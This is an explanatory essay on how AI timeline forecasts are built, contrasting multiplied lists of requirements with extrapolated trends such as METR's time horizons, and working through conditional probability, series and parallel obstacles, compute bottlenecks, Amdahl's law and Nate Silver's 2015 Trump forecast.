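# Weighing Obstacles Against Trends in AI Timeline Forecasts

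## Two ways to argue about when advanced AI will arrive

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach a particular level of ability, such as writing all of a company's software or doing nearly every job that people now do for pay. Academics, companies, professional forecasters and bloggers publish them, and in late 2026 their central dates run from 2027 to around 2050. The dates differ partly because people are forecasting different events. Much of the remaining spread comes from disagreement over method, particularly over where a forecast should start.

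One way to argue about when advanced AI will arrive is to start with a list of requirements. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten things that must all happen by 2043 for the world to have transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less. They gave each a probability, multiplied the probabilities, and got 0.4%.

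The other approach starts from a trend. Scott Alexander defended it in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He grants that no growth lasts forever, but points out that people who expect a particular trend to flatten right away have often been wrong. In his view, someone who thinks AI progress will stop short of a worrying level should either model what drives that progress or explain why a trend with no known end date should end now. Alexander was not answering Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, but his argument conflicts with theirs. Their argument makes very capable AI look unlikely until someone shows how every requirement will be met, while his makes it look likely until someone shows what will prevent it.

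The first type is a conjunctive forecast, which concerns several events that must all occur. The second is a default-growth forecast, which assumes that a measured trend will continue unless specific evidence points to a change. Both use a small amount of mathematics.

### Multiplying probabilities

Suppose a parcel arrives today only if it clears customs and the courier then finds the house. If the first step has a 90% chance and the second an 80% chance, the parcel has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance of arriving today. Adding requirements can never raise the overall chance, and usually lowers it quickly. Ten requirements at 90% each give about 35%. Ten at 60% each give about 0.6%, so a forecaster can think each step is more likely than not and still get an overall chance close to zero.

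Multiplying the plain probabilities like this works only when the events are independent, meaning that learning the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of the other. Flips of two separate coins are independent, so the chance of two heads is 25%. If you glue the coins together with both heads facing the same way, that chance rises to 50%, even though each coin still has a 50% chance of heads.

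Most real events sit somewhere between the loose coins and the glued ones, and for those a forecaster needs conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. The general rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose cheap AI chips have a 50% chance of arriving by some date, and utilities have a 40% chance of building enough power plants to run them by then. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance of both. But cheap chips would make new power plants more profitable, so the chance of enough power might be 60% with the chips and 20% without them. The overall chance of enough power is still 40%, but the chance of both is now 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, so the first estimate was a third too low.

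Under the same rule, each step in a longer list gets a probability that assumes every earlier step has succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they followed this rule, which raised some of their probabilities and lowered others. They expect a world on its way to transformative AGI to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world, but also to face a higher risk of war and heavy regulation.

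### Growth, doubling times and sigmoids

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over every equal period of time. People usually state the rate as a doubling time. A quantity that starts at N and doubles every d months reaches N × 2^(t/d) after t months. On a graph whose vertical axis goes up in multiples (1, 10, 100), exponential growth forms a straight line, which is why people in this debate talk about lines.

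Forecasts of this kind depend heavily on the doubling time. Going from an AI system that can manage 16-hour tasks to one that can manage 2,000-hour tasks, about a working year, requires a 125-fold increase, or roughly seven doublings. That takes 28 months if the doubling time is four months and 49 months if it is seven.

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that begins like an exponential, bends at an inflection point, and then levels off under a ceiling. Epidemics are the standard example. Suppose an infection in a town of 1,000 people starts with one case and at first doubles every day. On day 5, an exponential would be at 32 cases and a sigmoid at 31. On day 10, the exponential would be at 1,024 and the sigmoid, just past its inflection point, at about 506. On day 15, they would be at 32,768 and 970. A doctor with only the first five days of counts would find it very hard to tell which curve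 the infection was following, and it is similarly hard to predict how any trend will end from its early data.

To describe what to assume in the meantime, people borrow the term "null hypothesis" from statistics. In a statistical test, the null hypothesis is usually the claim that nothing unusual is going on, and the researcher calculates how often chance alone would produce results at least as extreme as the actual ones. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses only about 1% of the time, so nine heads is a decent reason to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

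In arguments about timelines, the phrase refers more loosely to the assumption a forecaster starts with and keeps until evidence overturns it, with no test or significance threshold. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that a trend will continue for another year, which is odds of 4 to 1. She then learns of a chip shortage and judges that such news is twice as likely if the trend is about to break as if it isn't. Her odds drop to 2 to 1, or 67%, so she still expects the trend to continue. A colleague who started at 50% and interpreted the news the same way drops to 33% and now expects a break. Their disagreement comes entirely from their different starting assumptions.

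### What a time horizon measures

The trend line people most often have in mind comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It plots each AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a chosen success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the task's length is an average of the times of their successful attempts. METR then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon.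 METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The even odds of success are an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

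Forecasters like the measure partly because human working time has no upper limit, whereas ordinary test scores stop at 100%. The series also goes back to models from 2019, long enough to show a trend, and anyone can state a forecast in its units and check it later. One forecaster guessed at the start of 2026 that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but a model released in February already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*). Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts the horizon's doubling time at seven months until mid-2024 and four months since, the same rates as in the working-year example above.

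The measure has limits. Its tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, and AI companies can most easily train their models on this sort of work. The people who set the human times are new to each task, and Wiblin thinks a worker who already knew the code might in some cases need only a tenth as long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. By May 2026 METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

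In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam emphasizes the gap between such tasks and real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that the systems reach 80% success on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after he adjusts for flawed tasks) and about nine minutes at Google. His estimates from the benchmark trend are more than thirty times longer.

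METR has since tried to measure longer tasks. It published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The exponential trend continues on tasks where a computer can check success, but not on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the newest models can complete tasks that take a human about one working week.

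### Current forecasts and what they forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May. Respondents forecast whether and when more than half of a panel will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters give 80% and 2047.

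The 2050 halfway point assumes that AGI arrives this century, so quoting the survey as "even odds by 2050" overstates the result. The implied chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation lowers the experts' conditional 25% by 2039 to about 20%. Both estimates are rough because they multiply one median answer by another.

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has mostly forecast a narrower event, the arrival of an Automated Coder. This is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. His co-author Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their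 Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened the dates only slightly but changed the method. They had come to doubt the time horizon as a guide, because nobody knows which horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They added two other trends, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers and the revenue of AI companies, and all three gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project also made clear that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it. A reader who accepts a 60% forecast on those terms, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule the event out, should lower the forecast to 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

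On 5 November METR published a study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based on internal company data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI assistance probably explained most of the gain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the study on trust.

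Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that level, a company would choose AI researchers with no humans over the best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

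Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, has questions on two events. The first is "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a fixed set of tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The second is the "first general AI system", which must also handle a robotic assembly job. In July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second. An online collection of predictions kept by jdinkla shows that in December 2025 the forecast for the weaker milestone was October 2027. If that record is right, the Metaculus forecast moved later while the AI Futures forecasts were moving earlier.

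| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
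| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

Other recent dates are harder to classify. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean post on whether anyone can score that prediction, notes that it comes with no definition.

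Definitions explain only part of the gap. Top-Expert-Dominating AI and the expert panel's AGI both exclude physical work, and the former demands more skill. Yet the AI Futures forecasters give it at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel's cost limit and its vote account for some of the difference, as does the AI Futures assumption of no slowdown. The panel also answered six months before METR's study of Anthropic came out. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than a decade. The two groups also seem to disagree about how fast AI will improve.

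People can also respond very differently to the November study. The AI Futures authors changed their forecast a lot because of it, while Mowshowitz thought people should have made much of that adjustment months earlier. Someone who trusts Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' ten-step list might hardly change their forecast, since faster AI research does little on its own to supply the robots that physical jobs would need, or to prevent a war. Whether an argument relies on a list of requirements or a rising line, readers have to decide how much it should change the forecast they already hold.

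## Deciding which outcome needs many things to happen

In the ten-step list, early AGI is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Someone could draw up a similar list for late AGI. For AI to stay well below human ability into the 2040s, current methods must stall, researchers must fail to find better ones, extra computing power must fail to make up the difference, and AI systems must add little to the research themselves. If each of these has a 60% chance, multiplying them gives slow progress only a 13% chance.

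To choose between the lists, a forecaster has to know whether each item is a requirement with no substitute or one of several routes to AGI, because counting the items doesn't show which outcome is more likely. If early AGI needs all ten things on its list, one failure is enough to make it late. But if late AGI needs four separate routes to fail, any one success would make it early.

A detailed story about fast progress can also look like a long list of things that must all happen. AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes how superintelligence might arrive within a few years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland agreed that many of the scenario's details are individually unlikely. He and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely on the main points, such as timelines and government involvement, and then had to fill in specifics,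 such as the exact goals the AI ends up with. The chance of the whole story coming true is tiny. But superintelligence could arrive with different goals, so that detail shouldn't be included when estimating whether it will arrive.

### Parts in series and parts in parallel

Engineers distinguish between parts in series and parts in parallel. The bulbs in an old string of Christmas lights are in series. The current runs through each bulb in turn, so one dead bulb darkens the whole string. A hospital with mains electricity, a diesel generator and batteries loses power only if all of them fail, so its power sources are in parallel.

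If a system has n parts and each works with probability p, independently of the others, then:

P(series system works) = p^n

P(parallel system fails) = (1 − p)^n

Suppose a system has five parts that each work with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If the system needs all five parts to work (a series system), it works 0.6^5 = 7.8% of the time. If it needs only one (a parallel system), it fails 0.4^5 = 1.0% of the time, so it works 99% of the time.

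Most real projects need several things to happen but have more than one way to achieve some of them. Suppose a project has three independent requirements and one way of meeting each, with a 60% chance of working. The project has a 22% chance of success. If each requirement has a second, independent way of being met, also with a 60% chance, then each has an 84% chance of being met and the project has a 59% chance of success. A forecaster who listed the requirements correctly but thought of only one way to meet each would give an estimate almost two-thirds too low.

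All these figures assume that the parts fail independently. If something like a war can make several parts fail together, then for the same individual odds, the formula underestimates the series system's chance of working and overestimates the parallel system's.

### Sorting the usual obstacles

Few of the obstacles people raise are purely in series or purely in parallel, and several change type depending on the kind of AI.

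| Obstacle | Closest type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | In between | A shortage slows the growth of computing power, but existing chips keep working |
| Power | Series at one site, in between worldwide | A data centre without electricity does nothing, but companies can build elsewhere or generate their own |
| Data | Parallel for coding and mathematics, closer to series for messy work | Where a computer can check answers, models can learn from their own attempts instead of human examples |
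| Money | In between | Less money buys fewer chips, and revenue can partly replace investment |
| New ideas | Parallel, if current methods might be enough | Either current methods work or someone finds better ones |
| Messy real-world tasks | Series for AI that does nearly every job | No amount of skill at tidy tasks makes up for failing at the rest |
| Regulation | Parallel if national, series if worldwide | Developers in other countries can continue unless the rules bind them too |

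The dispute over chips is mainly about when a shortage will begin to matter. Wiblin says the world's available computing power is tripling every year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. AI companies can outgrow the chip industry for a while by taking chips and memory that would otherwise go into phones and games consoles. He expects them to be using a huge fraction of all production by 2030, and after that they can't keep growing this way.

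Investors and customers both pay for AI because they expect it to be useful, so a disappointment could cut off both sources of money. In 2026 the evidence mostly pointed against such a disappointment. Wiblin reports that Anthropic sells its models' output for more than it costs to produce, probably more than twice as much. But the industry was spending about $600 billion on equipment that year and would need roughly that much annual revenue to earn a good return.

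There has been something like a test of whether AI needs new ideas to advance. According to Wiblin, commentators were saying in October 2025 that AI would not do significant jobs until it became 100 times more reliable, learned continually on the job or gained some other major improvement in its design. Two months later, tens of thousands of programmers were handing over sizeable projects to Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin knows of no progress in between on any of the supposed blockers. For that milestone, at least, those improvements weren't necessary, though they might still be for a system that has to do a whole job for years.

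People disagree most about messy tasks, meaning open-ended work with slow or unclear feedback. A forecast of AI that does nearly all jobs has to count these tasks as a requirement, but it is much less clear whether AI must master them to take over AI research. Ege Erdil, writing for the research group Epoch AI in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), thinks it must. He argues that a researcher's real job involves so much overlooked detail that automating it won't be much easier than automating remote work in general.

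AI systems are still bad at this kind of work. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where the company Andon Labs put an AI in charge. The AI found an electricity supplier and dealt with Swedish permits, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. In a simulated vending-machine business, the amount the best models finished with rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, while the test's creators think a good human could make over $60,000. The models are improving, but Wiblin points out that no existing test can show whether their performance on this kind of work is catching up with their progress on tidy tasks.

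Regulation is the obstacle most able to change from blocking some routes to blocking all of them. A law in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to carry on, but a coordinated international pause would stop every route at once, including routes nobody has thought of yet. Wiblin says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis all want the world to be able to carry out such a pause if evidence shows it is necessary. He also says that more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking for the tools to manage the speed of development. This support for being able to pause is still far from an agreement to do so.

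### When losing a driver only slows growth

Many entries in the table are "in between" because progress has several drivers, and losing one slows growth without stopping it. The clearest example is effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports Epoch AI's estimates that training computation grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold, so effective compute grows about 10.8-fold a year (3.6 × 3.0).

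Suppose, purely for illustration, that some future system needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is:

t = log(1,000) / log(g)

| What keeps growing | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to reach 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Computation and algorithms | 10.8-fold | 2.9 |
| Computation only | 3.6-fold | 5.4 |
| Algorithms only | 3.0-fold | 6.3 |

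If either of the two drivers stops improving, the wait for the system roughly doubles. A forecaster would therefore be wrong to assume that the system needs both drivers to keep improving, which implies it would never arrive, or that one is enough, which implies no delay.

Whether that delay matters depends on the deadline. Suppose each of the two drivers independently has a 60% chance of continuing at full speed and otherwise stops improving today. Reaching the target within four years requires both to continue, which has a 36% chance. Within seven years, one is enough, so the chance rises to 84%. Obstacles of this sort, such as a chip shortage, therefore lower the probability of reaching the target by 2029 much more than by 2043, and a list that gives them the same weight in both forecasts is mistaken.

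The table also assumes that each driver would continue at the same rate if the other stopped, which is doubtful. Erdil argues that researchers need a lot of computation to discover the most important algorithmic improvements, and that many of these only work at large scale. If a halt in computation growth also halved the rate of algorithmic progress, from 3.0-fold to about 1.7-fold a year, the wait would rise from 6.3 years to 12.6. Better algorithms can also speed up computation growth, because they make AI more useful, so customers pay more for it and AI companies buy more chips.

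Economists have a formula for inputs that can partly replace each other, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies it to AI research, with computing power K and research labour L as the inputs. With equal weights on the two, the formula is:

pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, so plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, only the scarcer input matters, much as in a series system. Forethought, a research organisation, shows that at ρ = −0.2, with computing power fixed, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30.

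A 30-fold limit is a real bottleneck, but it would still allow three decades of progress at today's pace in one year. This might not happen, because research problems get harder as people solve the easy ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from past data that feedback between better AI and faster research could more than offset those diminishing returns. Nobody has observed an AI company with unlimited researchers, so the value of ρ at that extreme is largely guesswork.

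### The case that something else will work

The best-known argument from substitutes is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with the funder Open Philanthropy. In 2020, Open Philanthropy had commissioned a report that estimated how much computation was needed to train a brain-sized neural network using deep learning, the method behind today's AI. The report's median date was about 2050.

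Yudkowsky thinks AGI's arrival date depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware they need given what they know. Knowledge accumulates, so the hardware needed keeps falling. Researchers also look for methods that need less hardware and time, whether or not a forecaster modeled them. He therefore argues that if AGI came as early as 2025, it might come through methods that some researchers already knew in 2021, and the 2050 estimate would be wrong. If it came in 2040, researchers would by then have found a method that needs less hardware, and the estimate would again be wrong. For the report to be right, deep learning would have to be slow to produce AGI, and researchers would have to find nothing much better for three decades.

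Yudkowsky says that the brain-based calculation is worthless, and also that its date is too late. His imaginary opponent makes the good objection that a worthless calculation can't show that even the slow route would get there by 2050, so AGI could just as well take longer. Yudkowsky admits there is "some justice to that" and splits his claim in two. He says that the calculation provides very little information about timing, and that he expects AGI sooner because of his own view of the field. His either-or argument then rests on his belief that thirty years is long enough for a big shift in a heavily researched field, although he also says he can't time such shifts with any confidence.

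Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-type models would level off not far beyond GPT-3, so that further progress would need a new method. By 2026, as Astral Codex Ten notes, no new method had appeared and the existing one had kept improving. Scott Alexander concludes that the early deep-learning branch came true and that Yudkowsky's reasoning was "basically on the mark". That conclusion is a little premature, since AGI hasn't arrived. But the case shows an advantage of arguing from parallel routes, which is that the argument can hold even when its author expects the wrong route to work.

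Alexander makes his own version of the argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He addresses people who think the danger is remote because large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind current chatbots, can never become AGI. Even if they are right about LLMs, he says, they still need to estimate how long the next paradigm will take, which depends on how big a change it has to be.

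He uses the Lindy rule for this, the assumption that if all you know about a process is its age, you should expect it to last about that long again. The transformer, the design behind LLMs, dates from 2017, nine years before the essay, so the rule suggests another nine years until an advance of that size. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, which suggests another sixteen years until an advance on that scale.

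Those figures mark a 50% chance. In a common form of the rule, if T years have passed since the last such advance, the chance of waiting more than another y years is T/(T + y). That chance is 75% when y is a third of T, so there is a 25% chance of an LLM-sized advance within three years and of a deep-learning-sized advance within about five. Alexander observes that people who think LLMs are sufficient expect AGI to take about that long. He also thinks the rule overstates the wait, because the field has far more researchers than it used to and will soon have help from AI.

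The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next advance as big as LLMs, and more than 48 years for the next one as big as deep learning. A sceptic can accept this formula and still think AGI has a substantial chance of arriving in the 2050s. The argument refutes the claim that AGI is safely distant if it needs a new paradigm, but it can't show that AGI is near, especially if AGI needs two or three such advances.

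Alexander also thinks AI companies ignore new approaches mainly because the current paradigm still turns more computation into better results. If it stopped doing so, they would try the proposals they already have, and after a few months of confusion, growth would resume from where it left off. A new approach might not need the five years that passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, because companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. On this view, extending the LLM trend might give the right date for AGI even if LLMs never become AGI.

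Other writers disagree about how plausible this is. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* moved towards shorter timelines after OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. He took this as a sign that AI companies are willing to try new methods when the current one hits diminishing returns. *Foom & Doom 1* goes further than Alexander and predicts that a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI will appear suddenly, which would push progress well above the old trend. One commenter replied that the success of LLMs is the only reason anyone has very short timelines. Without it, he saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years.

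That reply is hard to dismiss. The companies Alexander describes have proposals in reserve, but no one knows whether any of them works at scale. And o1 came from a new way of training an LLM, so it is weak evidence of how quickly anyone could replace LLMs altogether.

### The case that some obstacle will bind

Erdil starts from a trend, like the people he disagrees with, but he measures revenue. He estimates that remote work worldwide costs about $20 trillion a year in wages and asks when AI revenue might reach that level. He uses the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue as a stand-in for the whole industry's. If Nvidia's revenue keeps growing exponentially, it will reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years.

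Erdil doubts that AI revenue will keep growing at its current rate. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, and then the growth rate fell by a factor of ten. In Erdil's preferred forecast, the growth rate of AI revenue drops by about 30% with each doubling. Seven doublings would take seven years at a constant rate of one a year, but 26 years if the first took a year and each later one took 1/0.7 times as long as the one before. Erdil's median for full automation of remote work is about 20 years, and he gives it a 30% chance within ten. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier discussion, his median for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years, compared with 13 for the researcher Ajeya Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo.

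Erdil thinks a much earlier date would require AI research to speed itself up using software alone. He expects shortages of computing power for experiments and of real-world data to prevent this. He sees only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress will become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. He expects explosive growth eventually, but only after AI has automated much of the economy and can help build more of everything it needs. In his view, progress depends on having labour, computation and data together, so a shortage of any one largely holds it back.

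Some of the evidence since then counts against Erdil. He expected AI to become slower and more expensive relative to people as it took on longer tasks, but Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which found that the cost of successful AI work on METR's tasks stayed at around 3% of the human cost as the tasks got longer. Erdil also saw no reason for AI revenue per chip to rise much before broad automation. Yet the price of renting an older Nvidia chip, the H100, rose 50% in the months after December 2025, even though the total supply of computing power was tripling every year. These findings weaken his argument about costs but not his argument about data, and a few good months for revenue can't rule out a slowdown like the one that internet companies went through.

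Another argument for a binding obstacle uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share s of a job can't go any faster and the rest goes k times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If a fraction s of the work isn't sped up, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/s, however fast the rest becomes. A team that perfectly automates 90% of its work and leaves the other 10% unchanged can become at most ten times faster.

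*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this to the forecasts behind AI 2027. Those forecasts estimate that humans working without AI help or more computing power would take 3.4 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Humans would then need another 19 years to reach a superintelligent AI researcher, one vastly better than any human at AI research, and another 95 to reach superintelligence at every cognitive task. The forecasts fit all this into a few years by assuming that AI makes research 5 times faster in the first period, 25 times faster in the second and 250 times faster in the third.

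Dividing each period by its speed-up turns 117 years into about 1.8. By Amdahl's law, the total rises to 3.0 years if 1% of the work stays at human speed, and to 13.4 years if 10% does. These totals are rough, because they add up medians and hold the speed-up constant within each period, but they show that even a small share of work left at human speed can greatly lengthen the timeline.

A commenter on the post asked whether the law might apply the other way round, since humans must also have a slowest step and AI might be especially good at it. The author answered with an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI greatly speeds up 190 of them. The other ten still make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster. He conceded that AI could partly compensate by choosing much better experiments.

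The researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a stronger reply, which was that the AI 2027 milestones refer to an AI's weakest relevant ability. A "superhuman AI researcher" therefore has to be better than people at every activity that would otherwise hold the research back, and s is zero. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* accepts this and withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but its author says he might now expect the milestones themselves to take longer. Under this definition, AI still has to do a long list of things well, but it has to do them before it reaches the milestone.

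In his replies, Lifland says he expects AI to master coding only slightly before other, vaguer skills, because a months-long coding project is itself vague and offers few intermediate results that anyone can check. So he and the post's author both think a superhuman coder would have to be good at messy work, and they disagree mostly about how soon one will exist.

They also disagree about computing power, which could limit even a perfect researcher. Greenblatt thinks better judgment about which experiments to run could make a fixed amount of computation more than 100 times as useful. He guesses that the median employee of an AI company uses computation a tenth as effectively as the best one, and extrapolates that gap beyond the human range. This guess is reasonable, but no one has tested it.

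Wiblin gave four reasons in July 2026 why long timelines remain possible, and they cover much of the same ground:

- Nobody knows how wide a range of skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without people.
- Current models may lack some crucial ability that is hard to train, such as original insight or learning from few examples.
- Training on tasks that a computer can check may not do much for tasks that it can't.
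- AI research might become fully automated and still not go much faster, because it would run short of computing power.

On the last point, he notes that Anthropic's research staff grew from tens to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. If AI replaced all of them, he thinks the pace might double, or rise 10- or 20-fold.

These are reasons to doubt a fast, self-improving takeoff, but it would be a mistake to give each a probability and multiply. If AI needs only a narrow range of skills to improve itself, it hardly matters whether its training carries over to messy work. If the training carries over well, needing a wide range of skills is less of a problem. Takeoff therefore needs only one of these two conditions, along with enough computing power. If each of the three has an independent 50% chance, the chance of takeoff is 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%. Requiring all three would give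 12.5%.

Wiblin moved his timelines about a year earlier during the first half of 2026. He found fully automated AI research plausible by 2028 but still saw a very real chance that takeoff would take until the mid-2030s. METR's November studies are relevant to two of his reasons. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled, which suggests that a lack of computing power had not prevented a speed-up of that size. But the split between checkable tasks and work that needs judgment is what we would expect if skill at the first carries over poorly to the second.

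## Checking a product of probabilities for errors

Even when an outcome does require several things to happen, people can easily get the combined probability wrong. Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting an event into many stages and multiplying their probabilities to get a falsely low result. Several mistakes can cause this error, and a reader can check for each. Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast about an American election.

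### Silver's forecast of Donald Trump

In the summer of 2015, Donald Trump was in first place in the race for the Republican presidential nomination. Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, argued that August in "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom" that Trump would almost certainly lose. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive:

1. Free-for-all
2. Heightened scrutiny
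3. Iowa and New Hampshire, the first states to vote
4. Winnowing, when weaker candidates drop out
5. Delegate accumulation
6. Endgame

Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying six of these gives 0.5^6 = 1.6%, or about 2%.

Silver raised his estimate of Trump's chance of winning the nomination slowly. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he later wrote that Trump's odds were "higher than 0 but (considerably) less than 20 percent". In early January 2016 he still put them at only 12% or 13%, as Morris (2016) reported in Fortune. By late March, Trump had survived the first four stages and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance, and he went on to win the nomination.

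Trump's win doesn't prove much about Silver's 2% forecast, because things with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Suppose a reader was 90% sure that the right estimate was 2% and thought there was a 10% chance that it was 12%. A win is six times as likely at 12% as at 2%, so the reader's odds in favour of 2% would fall from 9:1 to 9:6, which still leaves the reader 60% sure that Silver was right.

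Silver was harder on himself. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion thread about his review of the forecast, quotes him as saying that 2% or 5% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. A modest change to each stage would have been enough, since six stages at 70% give 12%. Even then, he would have forecast that Trump would probably lose.

It is also unclear how much of the error came from multiplying. Silver admitted that he hadn't used a statistical model. The election forecaster Sam Wang agreed with this criticism and added that the data had long pointed towards Trump (Wang, 2016, *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*). A forecaster who ignores good polls can go wrong however many stages the forecast has.

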